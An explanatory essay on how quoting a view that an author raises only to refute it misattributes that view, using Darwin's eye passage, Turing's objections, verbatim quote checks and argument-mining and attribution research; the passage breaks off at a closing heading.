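# Opposing views stated in order to be refuted: how quotes of them mislead, and how to check whose view a quote states

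## What it means to quote a view the author rejects

Essays, scientific papers and court opinions often state a view in order to reject it. Someone who quotes the statement without the rejection can copy every word correctly and still attribute to the author the opposite of what the author concluded. A much-quoted example is in Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), which set out his theory of evolution by natural selection. In a chapter on difficulties with the theory, Darwin wrote that to suppose natural selection could have formed the eye, with all its devices for adjusting focus and admitting light, "seems, I freely confess, absurd in the highest possible degree".

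In the first edition, Darwin's answer begins with the very next words, "Yet reason tells me". He argues that the difficulty of believing that natural selection could form a perfect eye, "though insuperable by our imagination, can hardly be considered real" if three conditions hold. The first is that a series of gradations links a complex eye to a very simple one, and each grade is useful to the animal that has it. The second is that eyes vary slightly and offspring inherit the variations, which Darwin thought certain. The third is that some of these variations help an animal when its conditions of life change. He then looked for the gradations among the eyes of invertebrates. The absurdity is thus an opposing view, a position that a text states but that contradicts, or counts against, the author's conclusion.

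Darwin revised the book five times, and the wording of the passage moved. Darwin Online, which collates the six editions, records these changes among others:

| | 1859, 1860 | 1861 | 1866 | 1869 | 1872 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How absurd the idea seems | "highest possible degree" | "highest possible degree" | "highest degree" | "highest degree" | "highest degree" |
| A sentence on the sun standing still, between objection and answer | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
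| Darwin adds that the gradations certainly exist | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| What the difficulty is not | "real" | "real" | "real" | "real" | "subversive of the theory" |

Both versions of the sentence, with "possible" and without it, are genuine, but they come from different editions, and people who quote the sentence often mix them up. The Talk.Origins Archive's *Claim CA113.1*, an entry in a catalogue of replies to creationist arguments, prints the sentence with "possible" and dates it 1872, when the word had been gone for two editions. This error doesn't change the sentence's meaning. Darwin's changes to his answer matter more, because from 1869 he asserted that the gradations exist, which he had earlier only supposed. He answers the objection in all six editions.

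Opponents of evolution have nonetheless printed it that way for decades. Jehovah's Witnesses' *Disagreements About Evolution*, a chapter of a book on the origin of life, presents the sentence as Darwin acknowledging a problem, then says that nobody has solved it since. The chapter marks the missing middle with an ellipsis and puts square brackets where "evolution" replaces "natural selection". Nothing shows that Darwin's answer followed, because convention does not require a mark where a quote ends. The United Church of God's *The Miracle of the Eye* has Darwin "admitting" the absurdity, right after saying that the eye is "simply incompatible with evolution". Some creationists object to the practice. Old Earth Ministries' *The Deceptive Eye* (2006), a reply to a ministry that had just used the quote, says that the creationist organisation Answers in Genesis lists it among the arguments creationists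 should not use.

### Three questions about a quote

It helps to ask three things separately:

1. Are the words in the source?
2. Whose view do they state?
3. Does the author accept that view?

The holder is the person, group or body whose view a sentence states, whether the text names them or only implies them. Endorsement is the author's attitude to that view. The author accepts it, rejects it, concedes part of it or leaves it open.

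The words quoted from Darwin are in the source, provided the source is one of the first three editions.

It is harder than it looks to tell whose view Darwin's sentence states. An attribution cue is a word, heading or typographic sign that credits a view to a holder, such as "critics argue". The only cue here is "I freely confess", which points to Darwin himself, but he is confessing how the idea seems. Zimmer (2005) writes in *Eyes, Part One* that "seems" was the key word in the line for Darwin. Darwin shared the impression that the idea sounds absurd, but not the conclusion the sentence invites, that natural selection did not form the eye.

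The impression was Darwin's own. The botanist Asa Gray had told him in January 1860 that the account of how organs such as eyes arose was the weakest point in the book. Darwin agreed in his February 1860 letter *To Asa Gray*, writing that the eye still gave him "a cold shudder", though he reasoned from the known gradations that he ought to conquer it. Gregory (2008) recounts in *Introduction* that by April Darwin had "got over this stage of the complaint" and was bothered more by the feathers of a peacock's tail. But the conclusion belongs to an unnamed doubter. The sentence Darwin inserted in 1861 makes this plainer, because it compares the doubt to mankind's initial, common-sense rejection of the idea that the earth moves.

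A writer can correctly report whether an author endorses a view and still be slightly wrong about who holds it. Baker (2009), in *Darwin's eyesight?*, argues against evolution but tells her readers that the sentences after the famous one reveal what Darwin was thinking. She also writes that he "pretended to agree" that the idea seemed absurd. The letter to Gray counts against that, because Darwin would have had no reason to shudder in private if he had only been pretending for the sake of argument.

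As for endorsement, Darwin rejects the conclusion. In 1859 the rejection rests on conditions, and by 1869 he states that the main one holds.

The words of a quote alone don't show whose view it states or whether the author accepts that view. If a hostile reviewer in 1859 had written the same sentence, word for word, and stopped there, it would have stated the reviewer's own view. Even knowing who holds a view doesn't show whether the author accepts it. "Critics say the bridge is unsafe" may introduce a defence of the bridge, or it may come just before "and they are right".

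### Forms an opposing view can take

Five forms come up again and again, and they differ mainly in how much warning a short quote carries with it.

- The attributed objection credits the view to someone else. A columnist who supports a sugar tax writes, "Critics argue that the tax falls hardest on the poor", and then answers them.
- The steelmanned objection puts the case against the author in its strongest form, often in the author's own voice. An economist who favours rent control writes, "Rent control shrinks the supply of housing", with no cue at all, and spends the next page on why it need not.
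- The concession grants part of the opposing view. Darwin opened the chapter on difficulties with one: some objections were so grave that he could never reflect on them "without being staggered", but "those that are real are not, I think, fatal to my theory".
- The recital is a passage in a court opinion that restates what a party argued: "Defendants contend that the lease allowed them to keep the deposit."
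- The dissent is a separate opinion by a judge who disagrees with the court's decision: "The lease allowed the landlord to keep the deposit, and I would reverse."

Darwin's sentence on the eye is closest to the steelmanned objection, though "seems" is a slight hint that he rejects the view. Someone who wants to mislead with an attributed objection or a recital has to cut the opening words that show the view isn't the author's, and a suspicious reader may notice that the quote starts mid-sentence. The economist's sentence can mislead without being cut, because it is complete, grammatical and in the author's voice, and the only evidence that the author rejects it is on the following page.

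Quoted concessions pose a different problem, because the author does accept the point conceded. Darwin did find some difficulties with his theory grave, and a quote saying so misleads only when it stops before the "but" that introduces his reply. He also changed how much he conceded over time. Darwin Online's *Difficulties on Theory* shows that "grave" became "serious" in 1861, and that by 1872 he was only "in some degree staggered".

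A dissent differs from the usual case because its author accepts the view quoted. The judge who wrote the sentence about the lease believes it, and the mistake is attributing it to the court. The dissent and the recital in the list make the same point about the same deposit, and neither is a holding, which is a court's decision on a point of law that its judgment rests on.

### Short quotes as evidence, and the verbatim check

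This matters because people who see a quote often can't read the source, or don't have time to. The text is long, and they have only a few minutes to decide something about it. It is then reasonable for them to ask for a short quote, which takes seconds to read and, unlike a paraphrase, commits whoever offers it to words that someone else can look up.

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested how well people can judge a claim from such quotes. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then chose quotes to support the claim, and another expert chose quotes to undermine it. Participants who never saw the review estimated how likely the claim was. When they saw the claim alone, their median estimate was 50% and they guessed correctly on 20 of 51 claims, so they had no useful prior knowledge.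 The quotes helped modestly. With them, pooling the participants' estimates classified 65% of the claims correctly, with 2 of the 26 false claims and 9 of the 25 true claims accepted as true. That figure is somewhat generous, because Ought picked the cut-offs for pooling after seeing the data, and other cut-offs gave worse results.

The failures are more instructive here than the average. Ought found that many claims had the same structure. Call the false claim S, the short quote q and the full review t. On the quote alone the claim looked likely, but with the whole review in hand it looked very unlikely:

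P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

One such claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", meaning immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. The evidence for their age was scattered through the review, so no 200-character quote could convey it. In some other cases, 300 characters would have been enough.

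Ought's example involves figurative language rather than an opposing view, but the same inequality applies to Darwin. Let S be the claim that Darwin thought natural selection could not have produced the eye, q the famous sentence and t the chapter. A reader who has only q would have good reason to believe S. Darwin is an easy case by Ought's standard, because the clause that corrects this reading, from "the difficulty of believing" to "real", is about 165 characters long and would fit in a short quote. The case is harder when an author answers an objection over several pages, because no single clause contains the answer.

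Asking for quotes also creates an incentive to invent them. To catch invented quotes, a program runs a verbatim check, which searches the source for the exact text between the quotation marks and reports whether it found a match.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) built a check on quotes into debates where two debaters who had read a story argued before a judge who had not. The judge, a person or a language model, decided which debater's answer was right. The stories were science fiction with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words), and a whole debate could run to no more than 900 words, so the judge saw only a small part of any story. A tool tagged a quote as verified if it directly matched part of the story and as unverified otherwise, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes.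 Debate experiments can measure whether judges then trust those quotes too much, but the tag shows only whether the quoted words appear in the story.

Exact matching can reject a quote over small differences. The Jehovah's Witnesses' version of Darwin's sentence would not match any edition, because it contains an ellipsis and a bracketed word. That mismatch is useful, since the bracketed word, "evolution", is broader than Darwin's "natural selection" and widens what he called absurd. But an honest copy of the 1859 sentence would also fail to match the 1872 text, first at the comma after "eye", which Darwin's later editions drop, according to Darwin Online, and then at the word "possible". A less strict program could ignore punctuation or search all six editions.

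The quote that seriously misleads readers is the complete sentence, copied without error from the first edition, and it passes at any level of strictness. Readers need the sentence that begins "Yet reason tells me" to learn that Darwin rejected the conclusion, but that sentence is outside the text that the program compares.

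## How an argument states, answers and partly concedes an objection

Writers who raise an objection in order to answer it usually go through five steps, though they may run some of them together. A columnist who supports a sugar tax might do it like this:

1. She introduces the objection: "Some people worry about who will pay."
2. She states it: "The tax falls hardest on the poor."
3. She gives a reason for it: "Poorer households spend more of their income on soft drinks."
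4. She signals her reply: "But"
5. She replies: "the money will pay for free school meals."

The only warnings are the opening sentence and the word "But". Like the economist's sentence on rent control, either of the two sentences between them can mislead readers even when quoted in full. The sentence about household spending is harder to judge because it gives a reason for the objection, and she may well believe it.

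A writer can state, partly concede and answer an objection in one sentence, as in "Even though the project is expensive, we need to pursue it", an example from *Towards Detecting Counter-considerations in Text* (Peldszus and Stede, 2015). These steps can also take up a good part of an article. In the German newspaper columns that Peldszus and Stede studied, 68 objections filled a single segment, about a clause, and 37 filled two to six segments. Many of the longer ones came at the very start, where the columnist described the other side's position at length before switching to her own. Many also included evidence for the objection. Someone who read only the opening of such a column could mistake the opposing position for the columnist's, even if no one had quoted it dishonestly.

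### Four replies, and what the author believes

How an author replies usually shows whether she believes the sentence she is replying to. Suppose the columnist has just written "The tax falls hardest on the poor". She could go on in any of these ways:

| Her reply to the objection | What she writes next | Does she believe the sentence? | Does she think it counts against the tax? |
|---|---|---|---|
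| It is false | "In fact, richer households pay a larger share of their income." | No | It would if it were true |
| It is true but irrelevant | "It does, but poor households get all the money back." | Yes | No |
| It is true but outweighed | "It does, and that is a real cost, but the tax will prevent thousands of cases of diabetes." | Yes | Yes |
| It is true only in some cases | "It does where tap water is unsafe, but not elsewhere." | Only in a narrower form | Only in those places |

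She supports the tax in every row. A report that she thinks the tax falls hardest on the poor is wrong if she calls the objection false. It overstates her view if she says the objection holds only in some places. It is correct if she calls the objection irrelevant or outweighed, but it would still mislead readers who took it to mean that she opposes the tax.

Authors often answer an objection in more than one way. Darwin uses the gradations to argue that the doubter's conclusion is false, and in his 1861 sentence about the earth's motion he denies that sounding absurd is good evidence against a theory.

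### Rebutting and undercutting

Researchers in argument mining, a branch of computing, try to recover the structure of arguments from text, typically by dividing a text into segments and recording which segments support or attack which others. Peldszus and Stede (2016), in *An Annotated Corpus of Argumentative Microtexts*, follow James Freeman's theory, which treats an argument as an imagined exchange between a proponent, who presents and defends the author's claims, and an opponent, who questions them. The author writes both parts, and briefly takes the opponent's role when stating an objection.

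*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack on an argument. A rebutting attack challenges a statement, while an undercutting attack challenges the step from one statement to another. The paper's example is the argument "The lawn is wet. Therefore, it rained." Replying that the lawn isn't wet rebuts the premise. Replying that the sprinkler ran overnight accepts that the lawn is wet but undercuts the step from there to rain.

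This closely matches two of the columnist's replies. When she says the objection is false, she rebuts it. When she says it is true but irrelevant, she undercuts the step from the objection to the conclusion that the tax is a bad idea. When she says it is outweighed, she doesn't attack it but adds reasons on the other side. The reply that it is true only in some cases fits less well, because it rebuts the objection as a general statement but may not rebut a narrower version.

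Peldszus and Stede applied the scheme to 112 "microtexts" of about five segments each. Most came from 23 participants, who each answered questions such as whether shopping malls should open on Sundays. The annotators marked 108 rebuttals and 63 undercuts. Passages in the opponent's role were mostly rebuttals, usually of the text's central claim, whereas the writer's replies were mostly undercuts. Peldszus and Stede attribute this to a common strategy in which the writer concedes a possible objection, to show that she isn't completely biased, and then makes it irrelevant. If that is right, these writers often believed the objections they were answering.

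Some objections got no direct reply. The writer could outweigh an objection with another reason, or mention it so mildly that it seemed to need no answer. A program that looks for a reply next to each objection would find none in those texts.

### How often opposing views occur, and how well programs find them

In the microtexts, 125 of the 576 segments (21.7%) were in the opponent's role, partly because the instructions asked participants to consider at least one objection. The newspaper columns, from a for-and-against feature in *Der Tagesspiegel*, are a better guide to ordinary writing. Peldszus and Stede found opponent segments in 78 of the 124 columns, but only 172 of the 2,074 segments (8.3%) were in the opponent's role.

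The true share of opposing views is probably somewhat higher, because the annotators counted a segment as the author's own view if it contained both an objection and its dismissal. In one such segment, a columnist dismissed as unconvincing the argument that "teachers should be worth more than a one-Euro-job", a German make-work job for the unemployed. The whole segment expresses her position, but the words about teachers, quoted alone, express the view she rejects, so a correct label for a segment can be wrong for a quote taken from it.

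Peldszus and Stede then trained a program to label each segment as proponent or opponent, giving it more information in stages. The scores below are F1 scores for the opponent label, which combine the share of the program's opponent labels that are correct with the share of opponent segments it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| What the program could use | Microtexts | Newspaper columns |
|---|---|---|
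| Words in the segment itself | 0.497 | 0.225 |
| Also words in the segments before and after | 0.604 | 0.378 |
| Also grammar, connectives and position | 0.640 | 0.382 |

In the columns, even the version with the most information was wrong about nearly two-thirds of the segments it flagged, and it missed more than half of the real ones. Most of the improvement came from giving it the neighbouring segments. The best single clue to an objection was the German word for "but" in the *following* segment, which a short quote of the objection leaves out. Clues inside the objection included the German words for "of course" and "may", which mark a statement as a concession. "But" is an unreliable clue, because the columns had 195 uses of the two most common German words for it and only 105 separate opponent passages.

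Adding more texts helped only slightly. Skeppstedt, Peldszus and Stede (2018), in *More or less controlled elicitation of argumentative text*, collected another 171 microtexts from paid online writers. Their program labelled the two roles with an average F1 of about 0.77 on either collection, and the 2015 program had already scored 0.772 on the original microtexts. Training on both collections raised the score to about 0.78. Training on one and testing on the other lowered it to between 0.70 and 0.73, so part of what the program had learned applied only to one set of writers and topics.

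Later work has mostly tested a related task, in which a program must classify whether one segment of text supports or attacks another. Yeghaneh Abkenar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Open-Source Large Language Models on Argumentation Mining Subtasks*, tested four small language models on this task without giving them worked examples. Including the surrounding text improved the score in 10 of 12 comparisons. The best score was 0.931, on student essays, but 94% of the links in those essays are support, so a program that always answered "support" would have scored slightly higher while missing every objection.

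Cakar and Kristensson (2025), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, report stronger results on the microtexts. They added pairs of unrelated segments as a third category and averaged F1 over all three, which lowers the score of a program that misses the rarer attacks. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained further on this task scored 0.81, and a far smaller open model scored 0.79. However, people had already divided the texts into segments, which a checker would first have to do for a new document.

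Pirozelli and colleagues had GPT models build the whole graph, including undercuts. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, two annotators rated the handling of undercuts at an average of 2.90 out of 3, but only eight of the arguments contained any. Performance was much worse on student essays, where the score for finding which segments were linked was only 0.23, even when the researchers supplied the correct segments. A system that Morio and colleagues published in 2022 had scored 0.56 while finding the segments itself.

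### Working out which side a sentence is on

Suppose a program, or a patient reader, does get all the links right. It is then possible to work out which side each sentence is on. The example here condenses one of the microtexts into five sentences. Its links follow the pattern that Peldszus and Stede describe for a five-segment text:

1. Health insurers should cover alternative treatments.
2. Clinical trials have not proven all of these treatments.
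3. Yet the treatments demonstrably help patients who also receive conventional medicine.
4. Besides, many family doctors offer them anyway.
5. Few people would question those doctors' expertise.

Sentence 1 is the conclusion. Sentence 2 is an objection to it. Sentence 3 undercuts the objection, because the writer accepts that some treatments lack proof from trials but denies that this is a reason for insurers to refuse to pay. Sentences 4 and 5 together support the conclusion.

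Now give each support link the value +1 and each attack link −1. To find out which side a sentence is on, follow the links from it to the conclusion and multiply their values:

sign of a sentence = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the values of the links along the path. The sentence supports the conclusion if the result is +1 and opposes it if the result is −1. The path from an undercutting sentence runs to the link it attacks and then along that link.

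| Sentence | Path to the conclusion | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | attacks 1 | −1 |
| 3 | attacks the link from 2 to 1, which is itself an attack | (−1) × (−1) = +1 |
| 4 | supports 1, jointly with 5 | +1 |
| 5 | supports 1, jointly with 4 | +1 |

Multiplying the signs matters most when the author gives reasons for an objection. If she had added, "One popular remedy did no better than a sugar pill," that sentence would support sentence 2, which attacks the conclusion, so its sign would be (+1) × (−1) = −1. A program that checked only the nearest link, which is "support", might classify the sentence as supporting the author's conclusion.

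Errors add up along a path. Say that a program labels each link correctly with probability p, that its errors are independent, and that its only mistake is to confuse support with attack. The sign of a sentence n links from the conclusion is then correct with probability

(1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ) / 2

because an even number of errors cancels out. With p = 0.8, the sign is right 80% of the time for one link, 68% for two and about 61% for three. Reasons for an objection are at least two links away, so a program is more likely to get them wrong than the objection itself.

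The method also needs a stated conclusion where the path can end, and authors don't always write one. In *Generating Informative Conclusions for Argumentative Texts*, Syed, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2021) examined 200 posts from a Reddit forum where users defend a view and put it in the title. Only 12.8% of the posts repeated the conclusion word for word in the body. In 57.8% a reader had to infer it, and in 5.3% the post didn't lead to it. Some users may not have repeated the conclusion because the title already stated it. But Skeppstedt and colleagues also had to add the main claim by hand in 34 of their 171 texts.

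It is also often unclear whether a sentence supports the conclusion directly or supports another supporting sentence. This doesn't matter here, because the sign is +1 either way.

### When the author believes a sentence that counts against her

An author may believe a sentence marked −1, because the sign shows only which side the sentence is on. In the health insurance example, sentence 2 has a negative sign, but the author concedes it. In the original text she writes that not all these practices "may have been proven in clinical trials", using one of the words that mark a concession. It would be fair to report that she thinks some alternative treatments lack proof from trials, but not that she thinks insurers shouldn't cover them.

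If sentence 3 instead read "In fact, trials have proven every one of them," the author would be rebutting sentence 2 rather than undercutting it, so she would no longer believe it. The signs would still be −1 for sentence 2 and +1 for sentence 3. Because the arithmetic counts both kinds of attack as −1, it can't distinguish an objection the author accepts from one she thinks is false.

Many data sets and programs also omit this distinction. Skeppstedt and colleagues merged rebuttals and undercuts into a single "attack" label for their experiments, partly because no other collection of texts then separated the two. A program trained on those labels can learn that an author answers an objection without learning whether she grants it.

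Distinguishing the two kinds of attack would help, but it wouldn't settle every case. An author can undercut an objection she doesn't believe by writing "even if that were true, it wouldn't matter". If she leaves an objection unanswered, she may accept it but think it is outweighed, or she may think it too weak to answer, and only her wording can show which. A positive sign doesn't guarantee belief either. If the columnist writes, "By the drinks industry's own figures, the tax would save lives", the figures support her conclusion even if she doesn't trust them.

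### When the author cites someone who agrees with her

If a checker discounted every sentence that the author credits to someone else, they would exclude most attributed objections, but also much of the evidence that authors offer for their own conclusions.

Jo, Visser and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation*, give the example of a speaker who argues that everyone should be vegan because "Environmental scientists proved that vegan diets reduce meat production by 73%." The claim about meat production is her reason, and she mentions the scientists to make it more convincing. The claim therefore counts as +1 in the signed graph, and discounting it because of the words "Environmental scientists proved" would understate her argument.

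Jo and colleagues list two other uses of reported speech. A speaker may report a position in order to agree or disagree with it, as in "You say that you want attention, but", where "but" introduces the reply. Or she may commit a straw man fallacy by distorting what the other side said or selecting only part of it. The sentence may then not state the view of the person she names, or of anyone else.

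They also tested how well programs can identify what was said and who said it when speech is reported in the 2016 US presidential debates and online comments about them. Their best program, built on the language model BERT, scored an F1 of 0.87 for finding the words of the reported content. For the source, it scored 0.70 when the name had to match exactly and 0.85 when an overlap was enough. The task did not include judging whether the speaker agreed with the source, which is a separate question from where an attribution ends and how well newer models identify the holder of a view.

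The verb sometimes shows whether a writer accepts the view she reports. If she writes that scientists "proved" something, she is committed to its being true, whereas "argue" and "contend" don't commit her either way. Many common verbs, such as "say", are also neutral. "Economists say that the tax falls hardest on the poor" could introduce an objection in the sugar-tax column or be an opponent's best evidence against the tax.

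## How far an attribution reaches through a text

An attribution cue such as "critics argue" shows readers whose view follows but not where that view ends. A columnist might write, "Critics argue that the tax falls hardest on the poor. It also raises very little money." The second sentence could be the critics' next point or the columnist's own, and its wording doesn't show which. The attribution scope is the stretch of text whose content the writer credits to a holder. It can be as short as part of a sentence or as long as several paragraphs under a heading.

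### Three sentences that Turing rejected

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a paper on whether machines can think. He proposed a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator asks questions and tries to tell a machine from a person. He expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He then answered nine objections, starting with a theological one. The table follows the passage in order, with two of its points paraphrased:

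| Passage | Whose view it states | Does Turing accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I now proceed to consider opinions opposed to my own." | Turing's | Yes |
| Heading: "The Theological Objection" | None, but it introduces the objector's | |
| "Thinking is a function of man's immortal soul." | The objector's | No |
| All people have souls from God, but other animals and machines do not. | The objector's | No |
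| "Hence no animal or machine can think." | The objector's | No |
| "I am unable to accept any part of this" | Turing's | Yes |
| People who built thinking machines would not be usurping God's power to create souls, any more than parents do. | Turing's, but on the objector's terms | He doesn't commit himself |
| "However, this is mere speculation." | Turing's | Yes |

The objector's three sentences contain no "critics say", no quotation marks and no "seems", so all the cues that the view isn't Turing's are outside them. Someone could quote "no animal or machine can think" from Turing's paper, pass a verbatim check, and still credit him with a view he rejects in the next sentence. Even *God, souls, and Turing*, a later paper that defends the objection, describes Turing as having found it inadequate.

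A quote from Turing's reply to the theological objection could also mislead, by making him sound devout. He says he will answer "in theological terms", then calls the builders of thinking machines "instruments of His will". The argument is his own and supports his side, but it rests on premises he doesn't endorse. Shortly afterwards he says that theological arguments don't impress him much, whatever they support.

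It might seem safe to credit everything under an objection's heading to the opponent. Turing's other objections show why it isn't:

| Objection | How he states it | What he accepts |
|---|---|---|
| "Heads in the Sand" (thinking machines would be too dreadful) | In quotation marks, though he names no speaker | Nothing, and he thinks it too weak to need refuting |
| Mathematical | Plain sentences about theorems, one of them his own | The theorems, but not the claim that human minds escape such limits |
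| Continuity in the nervous system | Plain sentences about nerves | That the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, but not that such a machine therefore can't imitate it |
| Informality of behaviour | Plain sentences about rules of conduct | That no set of rules covers every situation, but not that people therefore can't be machines |

(A discrete-state machine, such as a digital computer, moves in jumps between definite states.)

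The theological objection and the one about informal behaviour both open with a heading followed by plain statements. But in the latter, Turing ends the statements about rules of conduct with "With all this I agree", and the opposing view begins only in the next sentence, at "From this it is argued that". In the mathematical objection, the opposing view also begins partway through, at "it is argued that".

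Two simple rules therefore fail within the same few pages of Turing's paper. A program that credits the author with every sentence without an attribution cue wrongly credits Turing with the theological objection. If it instead credits the opponent with everything under an objection's heading, it treats Turing's own theorem as a claim he disputes.

### Scope within a sentence

In "Critics say that the tax falls hardest on the poor", the grammar limits the attribution to the clause after "say". Other parts of a sentence may lie outside the attribution. Prasad, Dinesh and colleagues (2006), in *Attribution and its annotation in the Penn Discourse TreeBank*, discuss a newspaper sentence that begins "When Mr. Green won a $240,000 verdict" and continues "he says Judge O'Kicki unexpectedly awarded him an additional $100,000". They attribute only the extra award to Green, since the newspaper reports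 the verdict as fact.

Words that express feelings usually belong to the person whose speech the sentence reports. Eckardt (2018), in *The parameters of indirect speech*, imagines that Zelda passes on a phone call by saying that Anna had arrived in Rome and that "luckily, the weather was nice". The relief is Anna's, although Zelda says the word. The pronouns, by contrast, follow Zelda's point of view, so Anna becomes "she". Eckardt models this with two contexts, C for the person reporting and d for the person reported:

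- "I" = the speaker in C
- "luckily" = relief felt by the speaker in d

In a sentence that doesn't report anyone else's view, "sadly" expresses the writer's own regret. But when a columnist writes, "Critics say that, sadly, the tax falls hardest on the poor," the regret is the critics'. A quote that starts at "sadly" makes both the claim and the regret seem to be the columnist's.

Semicolons make the scope of an attribution less certain. In "Critics said that the tax fell hardest on the poor; that it raised little money; and that shops ignored it", the repeated "that" shows that all three claims are the critics'. Without the second "that", "it raised little money" could be the critics' claim or the columnist's. If the columnist had written "it raises little money", the change of tense would suggest that she was now speaking for herself, but only as a hint, because English reports don't always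 shift the tense. As Eckardt points out, Zelda could also say "Anna says that she has arrived".

A parenthetical cue interrupts the view it attributes, as in "The tax, they say, falls hardest on the poor", and the attribution applies to the words on both sides of the cue. Maier and Bary, in *Three puzzles about negation in non-canonical speech reports*, give the example "She would be late again, she said, so we shouldn't wait up", where the advice after "so" is also hers.

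Parentheticals also affect how far the writer seems to agree. If someone asks why John isn't at the meeting, "He's ill, Mary said" gives his illness as the answer and Mary only as the source. Bary and Maier (2021) argue in *The landscape of speech reporting* that a speaker who uses this form makes a hedged commitment, roughly that the claim is true as far as she knows. The commitment can be very weak, and the speaker can go on to say that she doesn't believe Mary. "Mary said that he is ill" normally commits the speaker to nothing about his health, but when it's used to answer the same question, it works much like the parenthetical form. Cutting "they say" from a quote therefore removes the holder of the view and turns a hedged statement into a flat one.

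### Reports that continue without a verb of saying

Zelda might instead say that Anna called yesterday and was quite talkative, then add, "She had arrived at Rome; luckily the weather was nice". Eckardt notes that listeners still take this as what Anna said, although Zelda uses no verb of saying. Out of context, the quoted words would sound like Zelda's own account of the trip.

Linguists distinguish two kinds of report that continue like this. In free indirect discourse, which is common in novels, the narrator keeps much of the speaker's tone. One example in Bary and Maier's *Unembedded Indirect Discourse* (2019) is "Someone was yelling at me. What the hell did I think I was doing!" The second sentence is close to what the person yelled, with "you" changed to "I". In unembedded indirect discourse, the writer reports only the content, in sentences that don't depend grammatically on a verb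 of saying. Bary and Maier argue that the two kinds look similar but have fundamentally different meanings. They add that the name "free indirect discourse" would suit the unembedded kind better, because the kind that now has that name is closer to quotation.

The clearest cases of unembedded reports come from languages that mark them on the verb. In their 2021 paper, Bary and Maier analyse a passage by the ancient Greek historian Xenophon. Many people say that Seuthes, who has just spoken, said things of supreme importance. The next sentence explains that it was winter and that sailing home was impossible. A Greek word for "for" marks it as a new sentence, so the explanation doesn't depend grammatically on the verb of saying. But its verbs are in the optative, which here marks the explanation as part of what the people said.

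On Bary and Maier's account, the optative gives a sentence two layers of meaning. If p is the statement that it was winter, the layers are:

- main point: p
- background: in a conversation already under discussion, someone said p

This explains why "for" links the reported facts to each other rather than one act of saying to another. It also explains why such sentences rarely appear without an earlier report, since they must refer back to a conversation.

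German has a similar form, the reportive subjunctive. Maier and Bary give this example:

| German | English | Verb form | Whose claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Er sagte, sie sei schön. | He said that she was beautiful. | Subjunctive (*sei*) | His |
| Sie habe grüne Augen. | She had green eyes, he said. | Subjunctive (*habe*) | His |
| In Wirklichkeit hat sie aber blaue Augen. | Her eyes are really blue, though. | Indicative (*hat*) | The writer's |

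The middle sentence contains no verb of saying, and only the use of *habe* instead of *hat* shows that it is still attributed to him. A German writer can continue this way for many sentences. If Turing had written in German, he could have put all three of the objector's sentences in the subjunctive, and readers could have seen that each one reported someone else's view, even when it was quoted alone.

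A subjunctive used to report speech shows that someone said a thing, but not who said it or whether the writer agrees. Other forms signal disagreement more strongly. *How do rumours and reportative evidentiality match?*, a study of recent newspapers, compares the French conditional with the German verb *sollen*, roughly "is said to". Near the word for "rumours", French journalists often used the conditional both to report a claim and to deny it, while *sollen* signalled distance from the claim much less often.

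Translation can remove the sign that a sentence is reported. *Redewiedergabe in verschiedener Form*, a study of German and Norwegian fiction and newspapers, found that German can mark independent sentences as reported in a way that Norwegian cannot. Solfjeld (2016), in *Indirekte Rede oder Autorentext?* ("Reported speech or the author's text?"), treats this difference as a translation problem. English translators have the same problem and can either add "he said", as in the table, or leave a sentence that reads like the author's own claim.

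A German indicative does not always show that a report has ended, either. Abraham and Nishiwaki (2020), in *Mood alternation in German*, write that colloquial German has lost the subjunctive entirely, but standard written German has not quite lost it. The contrast between subjunctive *habe* and indicative *hat* is therefore better evidence in a newspaper than in a chat message of where a report ends.

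In *Attribution and the discourse structure of reports*, Maier (2023) treats attribution as a link between a frame, such as "he said", and a report that may span several sentences. If a heading can act as a frame, the same analysis would cover Turing's objector, but readers would still have to work out which sentences the heading frames.

### The Penn Discourse Treebank's attribution scheme

To study attribution systematically, researchers need texts in which people have marked it by hand. The Penn Discourse Treebank is a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles in which annotators mark how statements relate, for example through "because" or "although". Prasad and colleagues' scheme records four features of attribution for each relation and for each of the two statements it connects:

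| Feature | What it records | Example from the newspaper | Annotators' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Who holds the view | "purchasing agents said manufacturing shrank further in October" | The agents, not the journalist |
| Type | Whether the holder asserts it, believes it, knows it or intends it | "Mr. Marcus believes spot steel prices will continue to fall" | A belief |
| Scopal polarity | Whether a "not" attached to the cue belongs to the content | "I don't think it's a main consideration" | The speaker thinks it is not a main consideration |
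| Determinacy | Whether the context cancels the attribution | "It is silly libel on our teachers to think" that they would teach better for more money | The writer credits nobody with the thought |

The source of a statement can be the writer, a specific person or group, or someone unspecified. A statement can also take its source from the relation that links it to another statement, so that one "he said" covers both halves of a sentence.

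Annotators also mark the words that carry the attribution, even if these are in an earlier sentence. In one article, a wine merchant, Larry Shapiro, talks about expensive wines. The remark that "older vintages are growing more scarce" appears two sentences later with no cue of its own except the quotation marks, so the annotators link it back to "says Larry Shapiro".

In this scheme, type comes closest to recording whether the writer endorses a claim, because "knows", like "proved", commits the writer to it. The scheme has no label for a view that the writer later rebuts. FactBank, another collection of annotated news, does record how certain the writer and each cited source are that an event happened.

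By default, the scheme credits an unattributed statement to the writer. In 34% of the relations annotated at that stage, at least one part had a different source. Prasad and colleagues write that someone who always assumed the writer was the source would be wrong "two-thirds of the time", but their figure implies about one-third. In Turing's paper, the default would credit him with "Hence no animal or machine can think" unless the annotator traced the sentence back to its heading.

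### Vague holders and negation

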